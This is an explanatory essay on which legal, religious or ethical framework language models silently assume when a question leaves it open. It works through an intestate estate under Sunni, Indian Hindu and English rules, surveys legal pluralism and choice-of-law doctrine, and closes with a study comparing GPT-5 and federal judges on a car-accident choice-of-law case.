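# Which Norms Do Language Models Assume When Several Could Apply?

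## What is a silent default among norms?

A silent default is a language model's unstated assumption about whose rules apply to a question. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People around the world ask them about law, religion, manners and morals, and many of these questions have different correct answers under different sets of rules.

Inheritance is a good first example because the answers are sums of money. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has died without a will, leaving her mother, her brother and herself, and asks how much each will get. After debts and funeral costs, the estate is worth £120,000, or the same amount in another currency. The father's parents died before him.

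### One estate, three divisions

Under Sunni inheritance rules, a widow takes a quarter of the estate if her husband left no children and an eighth if he did. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) applies the eighth in a worked case with a wife, four daughters and both parents. If the heirs are a widow, a son and a daughter, the children share what remains after the widow's eighth. MUIS's *Islamic law of Inheritance*, a booklet from the Islamic Religious Council of Singapore, quotes the Quranic verse that gives a male the share of two females. From an estate of 120,000, the widow therefore gets 15,000, and the remaining 105,000 is split into 70,000 for the son and 35,000 for the daughter.

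India's Hindu Succession Act, 1956, which also covers Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, has a simpler rule. Under section 10, the widow and each surviving son and daughter take one equal share, so all three get 40,000. If the father's mother had been alive, she would have taken a fourth equal share. This assumes that the father owned the property separately, since the Act deals with interests in joint family property in a separate section.

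In England and Wales, under section 46 of the Administration of Estates Act 1925, the widow takes the personal belongings and a fixed sum before the children receive anything, and then half of whatever is left. The tax authority's manual page, *IHTM12122*, lists the fixed sum as £322,000 for deaths since 26 July 2023, so the widow would take all of a £120,000 estate.

| | Mother | Brother | Sister |
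|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni inheritance rules | 15,000 | 70,000 | 35,000 |
| Hindu Succession Act (India) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Intestacy law of England and Wales | 120,000 | 0 | 0 |

For the woman who asked, the correct answer is 35,000, or 40,000, or nothing.

### What the question leaves open

Each row of the table comes from a different *normative framework*, a set of rules or standards by which people judge conduct. A country's law and a school of religious law are both normative frameworks. Others include a culture's norms, such as those about tipping in restaurants, and ethical theories, such as the view that an act is right when it has the best consequences.

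The woman's question is an *underspecified prompt*: the text she gives the model leaves out a fact needed to know which framework applies. Naming a country may not supply it. *Intestacy rules*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, warns that England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland each have their own rules, so "the UK" is too broad. In India, the family's religion matters as well as the place. Religion also matters in Singapore, where Islamic law governs the estates of Muslims who were domiciled there and left no will, as Karyawan's *Equal Shares of Inheritance for Muslim Children* explains.

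People often leave such facts out. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, has an underspecified question as its title, and its taxonomy of such questions begins with those that lack a component the reader would normally expect. To study what real users omit, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. When a researcher had rephrased a question after seeing an answer, they compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. In 45% of those cases, the missing information was scope, meaning a time, place, population or field. The sample was small and included only questions that researchers had rephrased, so the figures are better evidence of what users omit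 than of how often they omit it.

*Pluralism*, a different condition that often occurs in the same conversations, means that two or more normative frameworks have a legitimate claim to govern the same question. It can remain even after the user has supplied every fact. If the woman adds that her father was a devout Sunni Muslim who spent his whole life in London, English law gives all the money to her mother. But the family may also want to know what their religion requires, and under its rules the mother receives 15,000 and the children receive 70,000 and 35,000. The mother could inherit the whole estate in law and then give 105,000 to her children out of duty. No further detail about the father would eliminate either answer. Courts use choice-of-law rules to decide which legal system governs a dispute, but those rules were never meant to tell a family how to weigh a statute against a religious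 obligation. Ethics is even further from having a procedure for choosing between theories. Whether a doctor may lie to comfort a dying patient depends on the theory one holds, and the user has no missing fact to supply that would settle which theory applies.

A *default* is the framework that a model uses when the prompt does not settle which one applies. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) uses the term similarly, for responses that a model generates without any context about the user, to questions such as whether coffee is good for you. A *silent default* is a default that the answer does not mention.

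### Selection and disclosure

The woman could be told "Your mother inherits everything" or "If your father had his domicile in England or Wales, your mother inherits everything." Both replies use English law, so their *selection* is the same. They differ in *disclosure*, which is whether an answer indicates which framework it uses, or that others could apply. A woman in Lucknow would know at once from the second reply that it may not concern her, but after reading the first she may think she has no claim.

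The British government's online tool *Check who can apply for probate and inherit if someone dies* handles the same matter without AI. Users answer a question about where the deceased was domiciled, and the result page shows their answer below the division of the estate, so anyone can see that English law was selected.

Researchers have to decide whether to record which country's norms a model selects or whether it discloses that selection. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked models short questions about public rules and services without naming a country, then labelled each answer by the country it relied on. An answer counts as American if it names the United States or merely cites the IRS, the American tax agency, so the label records selection but not disclosure. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle information-seeking questions,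 grades disclosure. When nothing in the query points to a country, an answer that presents American law as universal loses the mark, but it keeps the mark if it "explicitly and prominently" acknowledges that the information is specific to the United States. An answer that opened with "Under US law" could therefore count as an American default in the first study and pass without penalty in the second, and both results would be correct because the studies measure different properties.

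Disclosure also comes in degrees. If a reply mentions "the statutory legacy", a solicitor can tell that it rests on English law, but the daughter can't.

### Knowing a rule and choosing it

A model may be able to apply a framework and still never use it without being told to. A researcher can test whether a model knows Sunni inheritance rules by naming them in the prompt and checking the arithmetic, but has to leave the name out to see whether the model would choose them.

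Most work on Islamic inheritance has been of the first sort. Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026), in *MAWARITH*, built 12,500 inheritance cases in Arabic and instructed models to follow the formal rules of Islamic inheritance law. A model had to identify the heirs, exclude relatives blocked by closer ones, assign the fractions and make them add up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, scored about 0.90 out of 1, and every open-weight model scored under 0.45. In a related competition, Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026), in *CVPD at QIAS 2026*, scored 0.935 with a system that looks up the relevant rules before it answers. These scores measure how well a system calculates shares when it is told which law to use. They do not predict whether the daughter, writing in English with no mention of religion, would see the figure 35,000.

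A model's default also doesn't show whether it can apply other norms. A model that tells her that her mother gets everything may still give the Sunni fractions if she asks for them. A weak model, however, could apply English law because it cannot calculate the Sunni shares. To distinguish these explanations, we need to test the same model both with the framework named and with it left out.

### Three answers that look alike

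Suppose the chatbot replies that under Sunni rules the mother gets 30,000, the brother 60,000 and the sister 30,000. This is a wrong answer within a framework, and it is wrong whoever is asking, because the model has given the mother, who is the widow, the quarter due to a wife whose husband left no children. Bouchekif and colleagues describe a real mistake of this kind. A person dies leaving a mother, a father and four maternal half-sisters, among others, and some models give the mother a third, although the sisters reduce her share to a sixth. Even here, "wrong" means wrong by the answer key, which in *MAWARITH* follows the majority opinion among jurists.

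A reply can instead be correct within a framework that does not apply. The daughter has written that her family is Hindu and that her father lived and died in Lucknow, but the chatbot tells her that her mother takes the first £322,000. This states English law correctly, but English law does not apply to her case. Wang and Suresh cite press reports of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

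In the last case, the answer is right within one of several frameworks that could apply. The daughter has given no country or religion, and the chatbot replies with English law. It is not yet possible to tell whether this reply is correct for her. It is correct if her father lived in Bristol. If two frameworks both apply to the family, as with the Muslims in London, it is correct but incomplete.

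Ordinary fact-checking catches wrong figures but can miss a silent default, because the answer may be correct under the rules the model assumed. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with financial questions. Over the same three years, one Indian mutual fund returned 14.72% a year to investors in its Direct plan and 13.97% to those in its Regular plan, which holds the same assets at different fees. Someone who asks for "the" return could receive either number, and both would match the records. Yadav and colleagues call it *frame collapse* when a model commits to one interpretation of an underspecified question without establishing or stating it. They list jurisdiction and the asker's tax status among the things a financial question can leave open, so a silent default among norms is frame collapse in which the question leaves open whose rules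 to use.

### Four terms from the experiments

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can specify which framework applies. A law firm in Mumbai could write there that all its clients live in India, so the model wouldn't have to assume which country's law to use. A system prompt can also change how firmly a model commits to an answer. Wang and Suresh asked each question with no system prompt of their own, with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single best response.

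That last instruction comes close to a *forced choice*, a test format in which the model must pick one option and cannot hedge, compare or ask. The format is good for showing which norm a model selects, but useless for studying whether the model discloses that it made a selection, because the format rules out the caveat that would disclose it.

*Instruction tuning* trains a model that only continues text to follow requests. Before this training, a model given the daughter's question might add a second question, as if continuing a page from a legal forum. Some developers publish versions of a model from before and after instruction tuning, so researchers can investigate whether a default existed before the tuning or came from it.

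A *model judge* is a language model that labels or scores another model's answers. Judges make large studies cheap, but a judge may share the assumption it is supposed to detect. For this reason, Wang and Suresh had a bilingual person label all 2,520 answers in their study and a second person recheck 150 of them.

### Why a default need not be a fault

Any direct answer must assume something. The answer in the English row of the table assumes that the couple were validly married, that there was no will, and that the father died recently. For deaths between June 1987 and November 1993, the spouse's fixed sum was only £75,000, so the widow would not have received the whole estate. The answer also assumes that the mother outlived him by 28 days. Otherwise, the law treats her as having died first, and the children take 60,000 each. A reply that listed every condition would be hard to read and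 no safer for most people. Listeners constantly fill gaps like these to keep a conversation going. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier linguistics work that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language.

Some gaps also make no difference to the answer. Yadav and colleagues call a gap *material* when filling it differently would change the answer by more than a set tolerance, and they score only material gaps. If the father had left a son and no other relatives, the son would inherit everything under all three frameworks, so it wouldn't matter which one a model picked. With a widow and a daughter, the choice of framework changes the widow's share by up to 105,000.

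Human advisers make silent defaults too. A solicitor in Leeds answers under English law without saying so, and few clients would want it stated, since the office's location makes it clear. A chatbot has no office, but it may have hints, such as a pound sign, a language or a turn of phrase, and a default that follows a good hint will often be right. However, a woman in Bristol and a woman in Lucknow can type the same sentence and receive the same reply, and if the reply is only "Your mother inherits everything", neither can tell which country's law it assumes.

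## How does law decide whose rules govern?

A judge who received the daughter's question about her father's estate would have to decide which law applied before dividing anything, and could not answer "it depends". Some legal scholars approach such cases through *legal pluralism*, the study of places where several sets of rules operate at once. Others study the choice-of-law rules that courts use to make this decision. These rules are part of a larger field, conflict of laws, which also covers whether a court may hear a case and whether other countries will honour its judgment.

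### Several laws in one place

By the usual definition, which the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry gives in *Legal Pluralism* (1988), legal pluralism exists wherever people who share a social setting live under more than one legal system. The first researchers to use the idea studied colonies, where European powers had imposed their own law on top of the law that villages already had. Later scholars applied it to their own societies, where factories, universities and families also make rules and punish people who break them. By that measure, nearly every society is legally plural. Merry warns that "legal system" could then mean any form of social control.

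*What is Legal Pluralism?* (John Griffiths, *Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law*, no. 24, 1986) separates two situations that writers had tended to confuse. Under *weak pluralism*, the state recognises several bodies of law, often one for each religious or ethnic group, and each has force in court because the state grants it. Under *strong pluralism*, norms bind people whether or not any state recognises them. Griffiths thought only strong pluralism deserved the name, because under weak pluralism the state still treats itself as the source of all the laws it recognises.

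An Orthodox Jewish couple in London live with strong pluralism, because their divorce is also subject to a religious rule that Parliament did not make and cannot repeal. Even if a civil court dissolves their marriage, their community will still treat the wife as married until her husband gives her a *get*, a religious bill of divorce.

The distinction between weak and strong legal pluralism is less clear than it looks. Shahar argues in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them* that Griffiths's distinction assumes the state is a single block, clearly separate from the society around it. English divorce law illustrates the problem. Under an Act of 2002, a judge can hold back the final civil divorce until both spouses declare that they have taken the steps needed for a religious divorce, so the state now supports a norm that it does not administer.

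Griffiths later came to prefer the term "normative pluralism" to "legal pluralism" because he thought law was not a theoretical concept in sociology (Kirchmair, 2019, *Descriptive vs. prescriptive global legal pluralism*). The newer term suits a study of chatbots better, since they answer questions about manners and morals as well as law. Kirchmair worries that calling statutes, customs and religious rules all "law" can hide differences in why they should be obeyed. A modern statute has a parliament and constitutional review behind it, while a custom or religious rule may also have a good claim to obedience, but on other grounds.

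### Three family laws in Nigeria

Nigeria has weak pluralism in its family law. A couple can marry under the federal Marriage Act, the customary law of an ethnic group or Islamic law, and their choice can affect both divorce and inheritance. The constitution provides for separate appeal courts in customary and Islamic matters.

When a state recognises several laws, its judges still need a way to choose between them. Merry, drawing on Griffiths, lists what the state has to work out: to which group a person belongs, how a person can change groups, when a group's law covers a particular transaction, and what to do when the parties come from different groups. The Nigerian Supreme Court faced the second question in *Olowu v Olowu* (1985). A man born Yoruba had spent most of his life in Benin City, and the Oba, the traditional ruler there, had accepted him as a Bini, a member of the local people.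 He died without a will, and his children disagreed over whether Yoruba or Bini custom should govern the estate. The court applied Bini custom because he had become a Bini.

India's Supreme Court limited the legal effect of religious conversion in *Sarla Mudgal v Union of India* (1995). Hindu law allows a man one wife, and Indian Muslim law allows him more, so some Hindu husbands had converted to Islam and married again without a divorce. The court held the second marriages void because conversion did not release a man from a marriage he had made under Hindu law.

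States also keep a veto over the laws they recognise. Merry describes how British and French colonial courts in Africa enforced custom only if it was not "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience". Nigerian statutes still contain a test in nearly those words, and the constitution now also rules out some customs. In *Ukeje v Ukeje* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down an Igbo custom that barred daughters from sharing in their father's estate, because it discriminated by sex.

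The custom a court applies may differ from what people practised. Merry reports Francis Snyder's history of rice farmers in Senegal, in which local intermediaries who knew European languages explained custom to colonial officials, who accepted the versions that best fitted their own ideas about owning land. Snyder concludes that "customary law" was a new product of the colonial state. This matters when scoring an answer as correct "under customary law", because the written version and the practised one may give different answers.

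### Berman's case for leaving overlaps in place

A Nigerian judge at least has a list of laws that one constitution recognises. The American law professor Paul Schiff Berman studies conflicts where no common authority has drawn up such a list. One of his examples began when French users found Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo!'s auction pages. A French court claimed power over Yahoo! because French law prohibited the material. Yahoo! replied that France was reaching beyond its borders, since Yahoo! was an American company publishing from the United States, where the constitution protects such speech. Berman points out in *Global Legal Pluralism* that the same complaint can be made against the United States, because if France cannot keep the pages from its own citizens, American free-speech law in effect governs France. Asking where the sale took place doesn't settle the dispute, because in one sense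 it took place in France and in another it did not.

Berman argues that lawyers usually try to eliminate such overlaps, either by applying only one territory's law or by writing one rule for everyone. He prefers procedures that manage the overlap without eliminating it. He thinks a decision maker should recognise that several communities may legitimately want their norms to apply, look for ways to reconcile those norms, and defer to another community's norm where possible. If deference is impossible, for example because the norm is violent or deeply illiberal, the decision maker should at least explain why.

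Berman (2018), in *Global Legal Pluralism as a Normative Project*, gives examples of institutions whose designers chose who would hear cases without deciding in advance whose norms would prevail. In twelfth- and thirteenth-century England, juries that were half Jewish and half Christian heard suits between members of the two communities. More recently, courts in Kosovo, East Timor, Sierra Leone and Cambodia have seated local judges beside international ones.

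Critics have replied that this tells a judge how to behave but not what to decide. Galán and Patterson make this point in *The limits of normative legal pluralism*, a review of Berman's 2012 book, using one of Berman's own cases. A Spanish citizen registered the internet address barcelona.com through an American company. Barcelona's city council demanded the address and won before the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that handles such disputes. The man then sued in the United States. An appeals court there applied American trademark law, which does not protect such place names, and let him keep the address.

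Berman thinks the court should have used Spanish law because both sides belonged to Spain. Galán and Patterson answer that the servers were in Virginia, so a judge who framed the dispute in technological terms could have found the closest community in the United States. Berman tells judges to look for the community with the closest ties but doesn't say how to rank those ties. Galán and Patterson argue that either any reasoned answer is valid or Berman is relying on an unexplained intuition about which one is right.

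Kirchmair makes a more general objection, borrowed from the philosopher David Hume, that describing how things are does not by itself establish what ought to be done. The fact that several norms overlap in one place is no reason to preserve the overlap or to defer to any of the norms. Either conclusion needs a further argument, which Kirchmair thinks writers on global legal pluralism often leave out.

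Galán and Patterson had also accused Berman of passing off ordinary liberalism as pluralism, since his procedures exclude communities that reject liberal values. Berman answered this charge in a direct reply, which the blog Juris Diversitas (2013) summarised. He admitted a liberal bias at the core of his view but said that the view also gives weight to values that liberal institutions do not always capture. He added that critics more often accuse pluralists of causing chaos, and that a position can't easily be both too radical and not radical enough. In the 2018 article he accepts that any working procedure excludes somebody, but maintains that a legal system with some pluralism built in is still better than one with none. In a discussion of the book on the blog Opinio Juris, he had also conceded that it is hard to say when a community is well enough defined to deserve recognition, and he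 left the matter to further work.

These replies answer the objection about liberalism better than the objection about guidance. On guidance, Berman says in effect that he never promised outcomes. His procedures are meant to get judges to consider and attempt deference, and he calls the question of which community's norms should govern a cross-border dispute fundamentally "unanswerable". That position is reasonable for someone who designs institutions, but it is less useful to the judge in the barcelona.com dispute, who must award the address to one side or the other.

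### The steps of choice of law

Courts use choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law governs a dispute. Every country has its own set of these rules. Galán and Patterson quote a standard description of them as rules of domestic law that select among several countries' laws based on factors such as an object's location or the parties' nationality. A *connecting factor* is a fact like these that ties a dispute to a legal system.

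The judge begins by classifying the issue, because different kinds of issue have different connecting factors. This classification can decide the case, as it did in *Haumschild v Continental Casualty* (1959). A wife from Wisconsin sued her husband's insurer after he injured her in a car accident in California. California law did not let spouses sue each other for negligence, but Wisconsin law did. If her right to sue was a matter of accident law, the law of the place of the accident governed and her claim failed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court overruled its earlier cases and classified it as a matter of family law, for which the connecting factor was the couple's home. Wisconsin law therefore applied, and the suit could go on.

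Next the judge applies the connecting factor for that class of issue. When someone dies without a will, an English court applies the law of the place where the land is to any land, and the law of the person's domicile (roughly, their permanent home) to everything else. The daughter's father could therefore have one inheritance law apply to a house in Lucknow and another to his savings. Most of the European Union instead applies the law of the country where the person habitually lived at death to the whole estate. Two courts can therefore apply different laws to the same facts without either making a mistake, because their choice-of-law rules differ. This is one reason lawyers care where a case begins.

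Once the factor identifies a legal system, the court must decide how much of it to use. The court keeps its own procedure, so an English judge who applies Egyptian law still follows English rules about filing deadlines and how witnesses appear. A harder problem is that the foreign system has its own choice-of-law rules, which may refer back to the law of the court's own country. Lawyers call this *renvoi*. Many modern codes avoid the resulting loop by requiring the court to apply only the foreign country's ordinary rules, such as those on accidents or contracts, and to ignore its choice-of-law rules.

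Last, the judge checks whether the result would offend the public policy of the forum, the legal system of the court hearing the case. This exception is narrow. In *Loucks v Standard Oil* (1918), a New York court enforced a Massachusetts statute that set damages for a death by how blameworthy the defendant had been, although New York measured damages differently. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a mere difference from New York law was no reason to refuse, and he reserved the exception for foreign law that would violate "some fundamental principle of justice, some prevalent conception of good morals" or some deep-rooted tradition. Half a century later, in *Oppenheimer v Cattermole*, members of Britain's highest court considered a Nazi decree of 1941 that took away the nationality and property of Jews who had left Germany. They said an English court should not recognise so grave a breach of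 human rights as law at all.

The exception depends on the result in the case at hand, so a country can object to an institution and still give effect to some of its consequences. For example, a man cannot marry a second wife in England, but if he validly married two women abroad, an English court can let either of them claim support from his estate.

Under both public policy and the colonial repugnancy test, a court agrees to apply someone else's norms but can refuse any that go too far by the court's own standards. The two differ in who had agreed to the arrangement. New York and Massachusetts courts could each refuse to apply the other's law, but a village in colonial Nigeria had no court that could reject English law as repugnant.

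### A fixed rule and a flexible standard

American courts got most of their practice with connecting factors, and had their longest argument about them, in cases about car and railway accidents. The older approach was a fixed rule that the law of the place of the injury governs. In *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v Carroll* (1892), a railway worker from Alabama sued his employer, an Alabama company. While the train was in Alabama, other employees had failed to notice a faulty link between two freight cars. The link broke in Mississippi and injured him. Alabama law would have made the railway pay for its employees' carelessness, but Mississippi law did not. Alabama's highest court applied Mississippi law, so he got nothing, though he would have had a claim if the link had broken before the train left Alabama.

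New York's highest court abandoned that rule in *Babcock v Jackson* (1963). Georgia Babcock was on a weekend trip to Ontario with friends when their car hit a stone wall. An Ontario statute barred passengers riding for free from suing their driver. The court asked which place had the greatest concern with this particular issue. Passenger and driver were both New Yorkers, and their trip had begun in New York and was to end there. Only the crash had happened in Ontario. The court applied New York law and let her sue.

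In 1971 the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law, put a standard of this kind into its second *Restatement* on the subject. It applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. A judge weighs where the injury happened, where the careless conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship was centred, in light of broader policies such as the parties' expectations and the interests of the states concerned.

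Under the fixed rule, lawyers can predict the governing law from a map, and a Mississippi court and an Alabama court should agree, but the rule also leads to the result in *Carroll*. The standard avoids that result but leaves the judge to set the weights, which is close to Galán and Patterson's criticism of Berman. Two careful judges could count the same contacts and choose different laws. European legislators combined the two approaches. Their rule for accidents starts with the law of the country where the damage occurs, switches to the law of the parties' shared home country if they have one, and lets the judge depart from both if another country is manifestly more closely connected. Britain has kept that rule since leaving the EU. Researchers have used an invented car accident to test whether American federal judges and GPT-5 follow a fixed rule more faithfully than a standard.

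### When the parties choose

People who make a contract can often avoid all this by choosing which law governs it. A German manufacturer and a Brazilian buyer may agree on English law even if neither has any connection with England, and courts across Europe will respect the choice. American courts usually require a substantial connection or some other reasonable basis for the choice. The parties have less freedom when one side has little bargaining power. Under European contract rules, a trader who sells to a consumer in the consumer's own country can't use a choice-of-law clause to remove protections that are mandatory under the consumer's home law. Berman's approach leaves less room for such choices. Galán and Patterson note that he expects it to produce more decisions under norms the parties did not know about in advance, and that he gives little weight to the parties' own wishes.

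Parties also cannot choose any set of rules they like to govern a contract. In *Shamil Bank of Bahrain v Beximco Pharmaceuticals* (2004), an Islamic bank had provided money to companies in Bangladesh under agreements to be governed by English law, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". When the bank sued for repayment, the borrowers argued that the agreements were really loans at interest, which Islamic law forbids, and were therefore void. The English Court of Appeal rejected the argument, and the borrowers had to pay. The treaty on contracts then in force allowed parties to choose only the law of a country, and Islamic law is not the law of a country. The court also held that a contract could not have two governing laws at once, and the judges did not think the parties had meant to ask an English court to settle disputed points of religious doctrine.

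The written contract named two normative frameworks, and the court gave effect to only one. In Griffiths's terms, the bank and its customers may well have considered themselves bound by the religious norms, but those norms had no force in the lawsuit. Arbitration is more flexible, because English law lets parties ask an arbitrator to decide by considerations other than a country's law, including religious ones.

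### When nobody mentions foreign law

Often nobody raises the question of whose law governs, though everything so far assumes that someone has. For example, two British tourists are in a hire car crash in Portugal, and one sues the other in Manchester. Both lawyers write about English negligence law because it is what they know, and the judge decides the case under English law without anyone checking whether Portuguese law would have led to a different result.

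The British Supreme Court explained what happens in such a case in *FS Cairo v Brownlie* (2021). In 2010, Lady Brownlie and her husband, Sir Ian Brownlie, were staying at a hotel in Cairo and took a car trip that she had booked with the concierge. The car crashed, killing Sir Ian and his daughter and injuring Lady Brownlie. She sued the Egyptian company that ran the hotel. Because the company was foreign, she had to show the English court that her claim had a reasonable prospect of success. She relied on Egyptian law, and the company objected that she had not provided enough evidence of what that law was.

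Lord Leggatt, with the agreement of the other four judges on this point, separated two ideas that earlier cases had blurred. Under the *default rule*, an English court applies English law if neither side pleads that foreign law governs. The court applies English law in its own right, without assuming anything about Egyptian law, because in an adversarial system the parties decide what to argue about. The *presumption of similarity* applies when a party says that Egyptian law governs but the evidence about it has gaps. The court then infers that Egyptian law on the matter is probably much like English law. This inference is factual, and it can be unreasonable. A judge might fairly presume that Egyptian law makes a careless driver pay for the harm, but not that Egypt has copied the details of an English tax statute. The presumption carries more weight at an early stage, when a claimant needs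 only an arguable case, than at trial.

Lady Brownlie had pleaded Egyptian law herself, so she could not rely on the default rule. She could still rely on the presumption, and the court let her claim go ahead.

The two ideas also suggest two possible explanations for a chatbot's answer that doesn't say which country's law it uses. The same reply, "your mother inherits everything", could come from using English law because nothing in the question suggested another, or from the false factual assumption that inheritance works in much the same way everywhere.

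The court's default also has a justification that does not apply to the chatbot. Both sides in an English trial know that they are in England, both can have lawyers, and either could have raised Egyptian law, so their silence is a kind of decision. But a user who has never heard that Scotland has its own inheritance rules is not making a decision when they don't mention Scotland.

Other legal systems treat silence differently. A German judge must apply German choice-of-law rules whether or not the parties mention them, and must find out what the foreign law is, often by commissioning an opinion from a research institute. In *Walton v Arabian American Oil Co.* (1956), an American federal appeals court heard the case of an Arkansas man whose car had been hit in Saudi Arabia by one of the company's trucks. He sued in New York and offered no evidence of Saudi law. The court would neither apply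 New York law by default nor presume that Saudi law was similar, so he lost. All three responses to silence are defensible. The English courts applied home law, the German courts researched the foreign law, and the American court ruled against the party who needed the foreign law but hadn't proved it. American federal courts have since adopted a rule that lets judges research foreign law themselves.

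### Do judges favour the law they know?

Lawyers have long suspected that judges lean towards home law even when someone raises the question of which law applies. Judges already know home law, it takes less work to apply, and a flexible standard gives them room to choose it. The evidence is mixed. Patrick Borchers, in *The Choice-of-Law Revolution* (1992), compared several hundred American decisions and found that courts using the modern standards applied forum law more often than courts using the old fixed rules. The modern standards differed little from one another in this, despite their different theories. Christopher Whytock, in *Myth of Mess?* (2009), studied published decisions by American federal trial courts on accidents and other wrongs with an international element. He found no bias towards American law, and found that choice-of-law doctrine did influence the outcomes.

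The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because Borchers's cases came mostly from disputes between American states and Whytock's from disputes between countries. Both also used decisions in which a judge had discussed choice of law, and these are not a representative sample. Parties settle when the governing law is obvious, and claimants choose the court, often with its law in mind. More important, such studies miss cases like that of the two tourists in Manchester, where nobody asks which law applies. Home law may gain most from these cases, but they produce no choice-of-law decision to count.

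### From countries to cultures

In *From Multiculturalism to Technique* (2012), Karen Knop, Ralf Michaels and Annelise Riles propose a wider use for choice-of-law methods, starting with a dispute within feminism. When a practice such as veiling or polygamy comes before a Western court or legislature, one side defends women's equality and the other defends the culture's autonomy. The debate stalls, partly because nobody can say what "the culture" is. Knop, Michaels and Riles suggest treating the conflict like a choice-of-law problem.

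In their deliberately mundane example, a Japanese father and daughter in California fall out over a transfer of company shares. A public debate about the dispute would soon become one about patriarchy, Japan and the West. A conflicts lawyer asks the narrower questions of whether it concerns company law, gifts or family relations, and which legal system governs each part. The lawyer can apply one country's law to the company and another's to the family, a technique known as *dépeçage*, so the court doesn't have to accept or reject "Japanese culture" as a whole. Galán and Patterson are otherwise hard on pluralists, but they fairly describe the appeal of this approach, which is that its technical form lets a court deal with a difference without first settling the larger social conflict behind it.

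The gain comes mainly from the first step, classification, in which someone has to say exactly what the dispute is about. A question such as "should a daughter obey her father about money?" becomes several questions, and the two frameworks may agree on some of them.

The later steps transfer less well. A connecting factor works because legal systems have boundaries. A surveyor can determine whether the train had reached Mississippi, but a culture has no such boundary, and its members disagree about what it requires. The father and the daughter may both be appealing to Japanese custom. Treating one version of a culture as official is risky, as Merry's account of customary law in Senegal illustrates, because whoever supplies that version gains power over everyone else in the culture.

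The method for choosing between laws is also part of a particular legal system. The California court would classify the dispute in California's categories, use California's connecting factors, and be able to refuse foreign law that violates California's public policy. The father and daughter can accept this because the court has authority over them both, whatever they think of its reasoning. Two cultures that meet outside a court have no such forum, so if one of them supplies the method, it has already assumed the role of judge.

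The legal approach fits ethical theories even less well. Ontario's law can apply to an accident in Ontario because Ontario governs the road. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics have no territory, and each is meant to hold everywhere. A judge can also apply Mississippi law without believing that it is better than Alabama's. It is hard to see what it would mean to choose a moral theory for a dying patient's care in the same way, based on where she fell ill rather than on whether the theory is right.

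## Can a model apply a choice-of-law rule when it is given one?

In 2017 and 2018, Klerman and Spamann asked 61 American federal judges which state's law governed the invented car accident, and they reported the results in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same case materials to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. Their test supplied a rule for choosing a law and checked the model's choice, whereas the tests of Islamic inheritance named a law and checked the arithmetic.

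### One crash, two states' laws

Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has put her *non-economic damages* (money for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life) at $750,000. Under Nebraska law, she could recover all of it, and Rodgers would have to pay roughly half himself. Kansas law, as the papers state it, caps such damages at $250,000.

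Both friends lived in one of these states and crashed in the other. Rodgers then moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, so Parker sues him there. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota uses the "most significant relationship" standard from the second *Restatement*. Klerman and Spamann read that state's precedents as pointing to the law of the state where both parties lived at the time of the crash.

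The experiment used eight versions of one case, made by varying three things with two values each: the forum; which state was the site of the accident and which was the parties' shared home; and which party deserved more sympathy. It varied sympathy through details such as whether a person worked as a paramedic or sold drugs. Each judge received one version and had 50 minutes to read the findings of fact, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of every case and statute cited.

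Crossing the forum with the location makes shortcuts detectable. A reader who always chose Kansas law would give the designated answer, the one the design counts as correct, in exactly half of the eight versions. The same is true of a reader who always chose Nebraska law, the law of the place of the accident, or the law of the shared home. To get all eight right, a reader has to check which forum is hearing the case and apply its doctrine.

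### Two hundred runs and 61 judges

Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times. It gave the designated answer in all 200 runs, as did 32 of the 61 judges (52%). Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The table combines the versions that differ only in sympathy.

| Forum | Accident | Shared home | Designated law | Judges choosing it | GPT-5 runs choosing it |
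|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

A model can be consistent without following a rule. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment testing whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a better deal came along and damages could fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. At least one of these two models had a fixed leaning. In the crash case, a fixed leaning would have produced a score of 50%.

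Posner and Saran accept, however, that the 200 runs are more like asking one person the same question many times than asking 200 judges, so the result shows that GPT-5 is consistent on one dispute. The result may also depend on the prompt's wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) systematically varied the questions about 138 insurance scenarios and found that models' legal interpretations were unstable. GPT-5 still scored 100% when a reworded system prompt said that the case was an experiment and its facts were deliberate, but this tested only one rewording.

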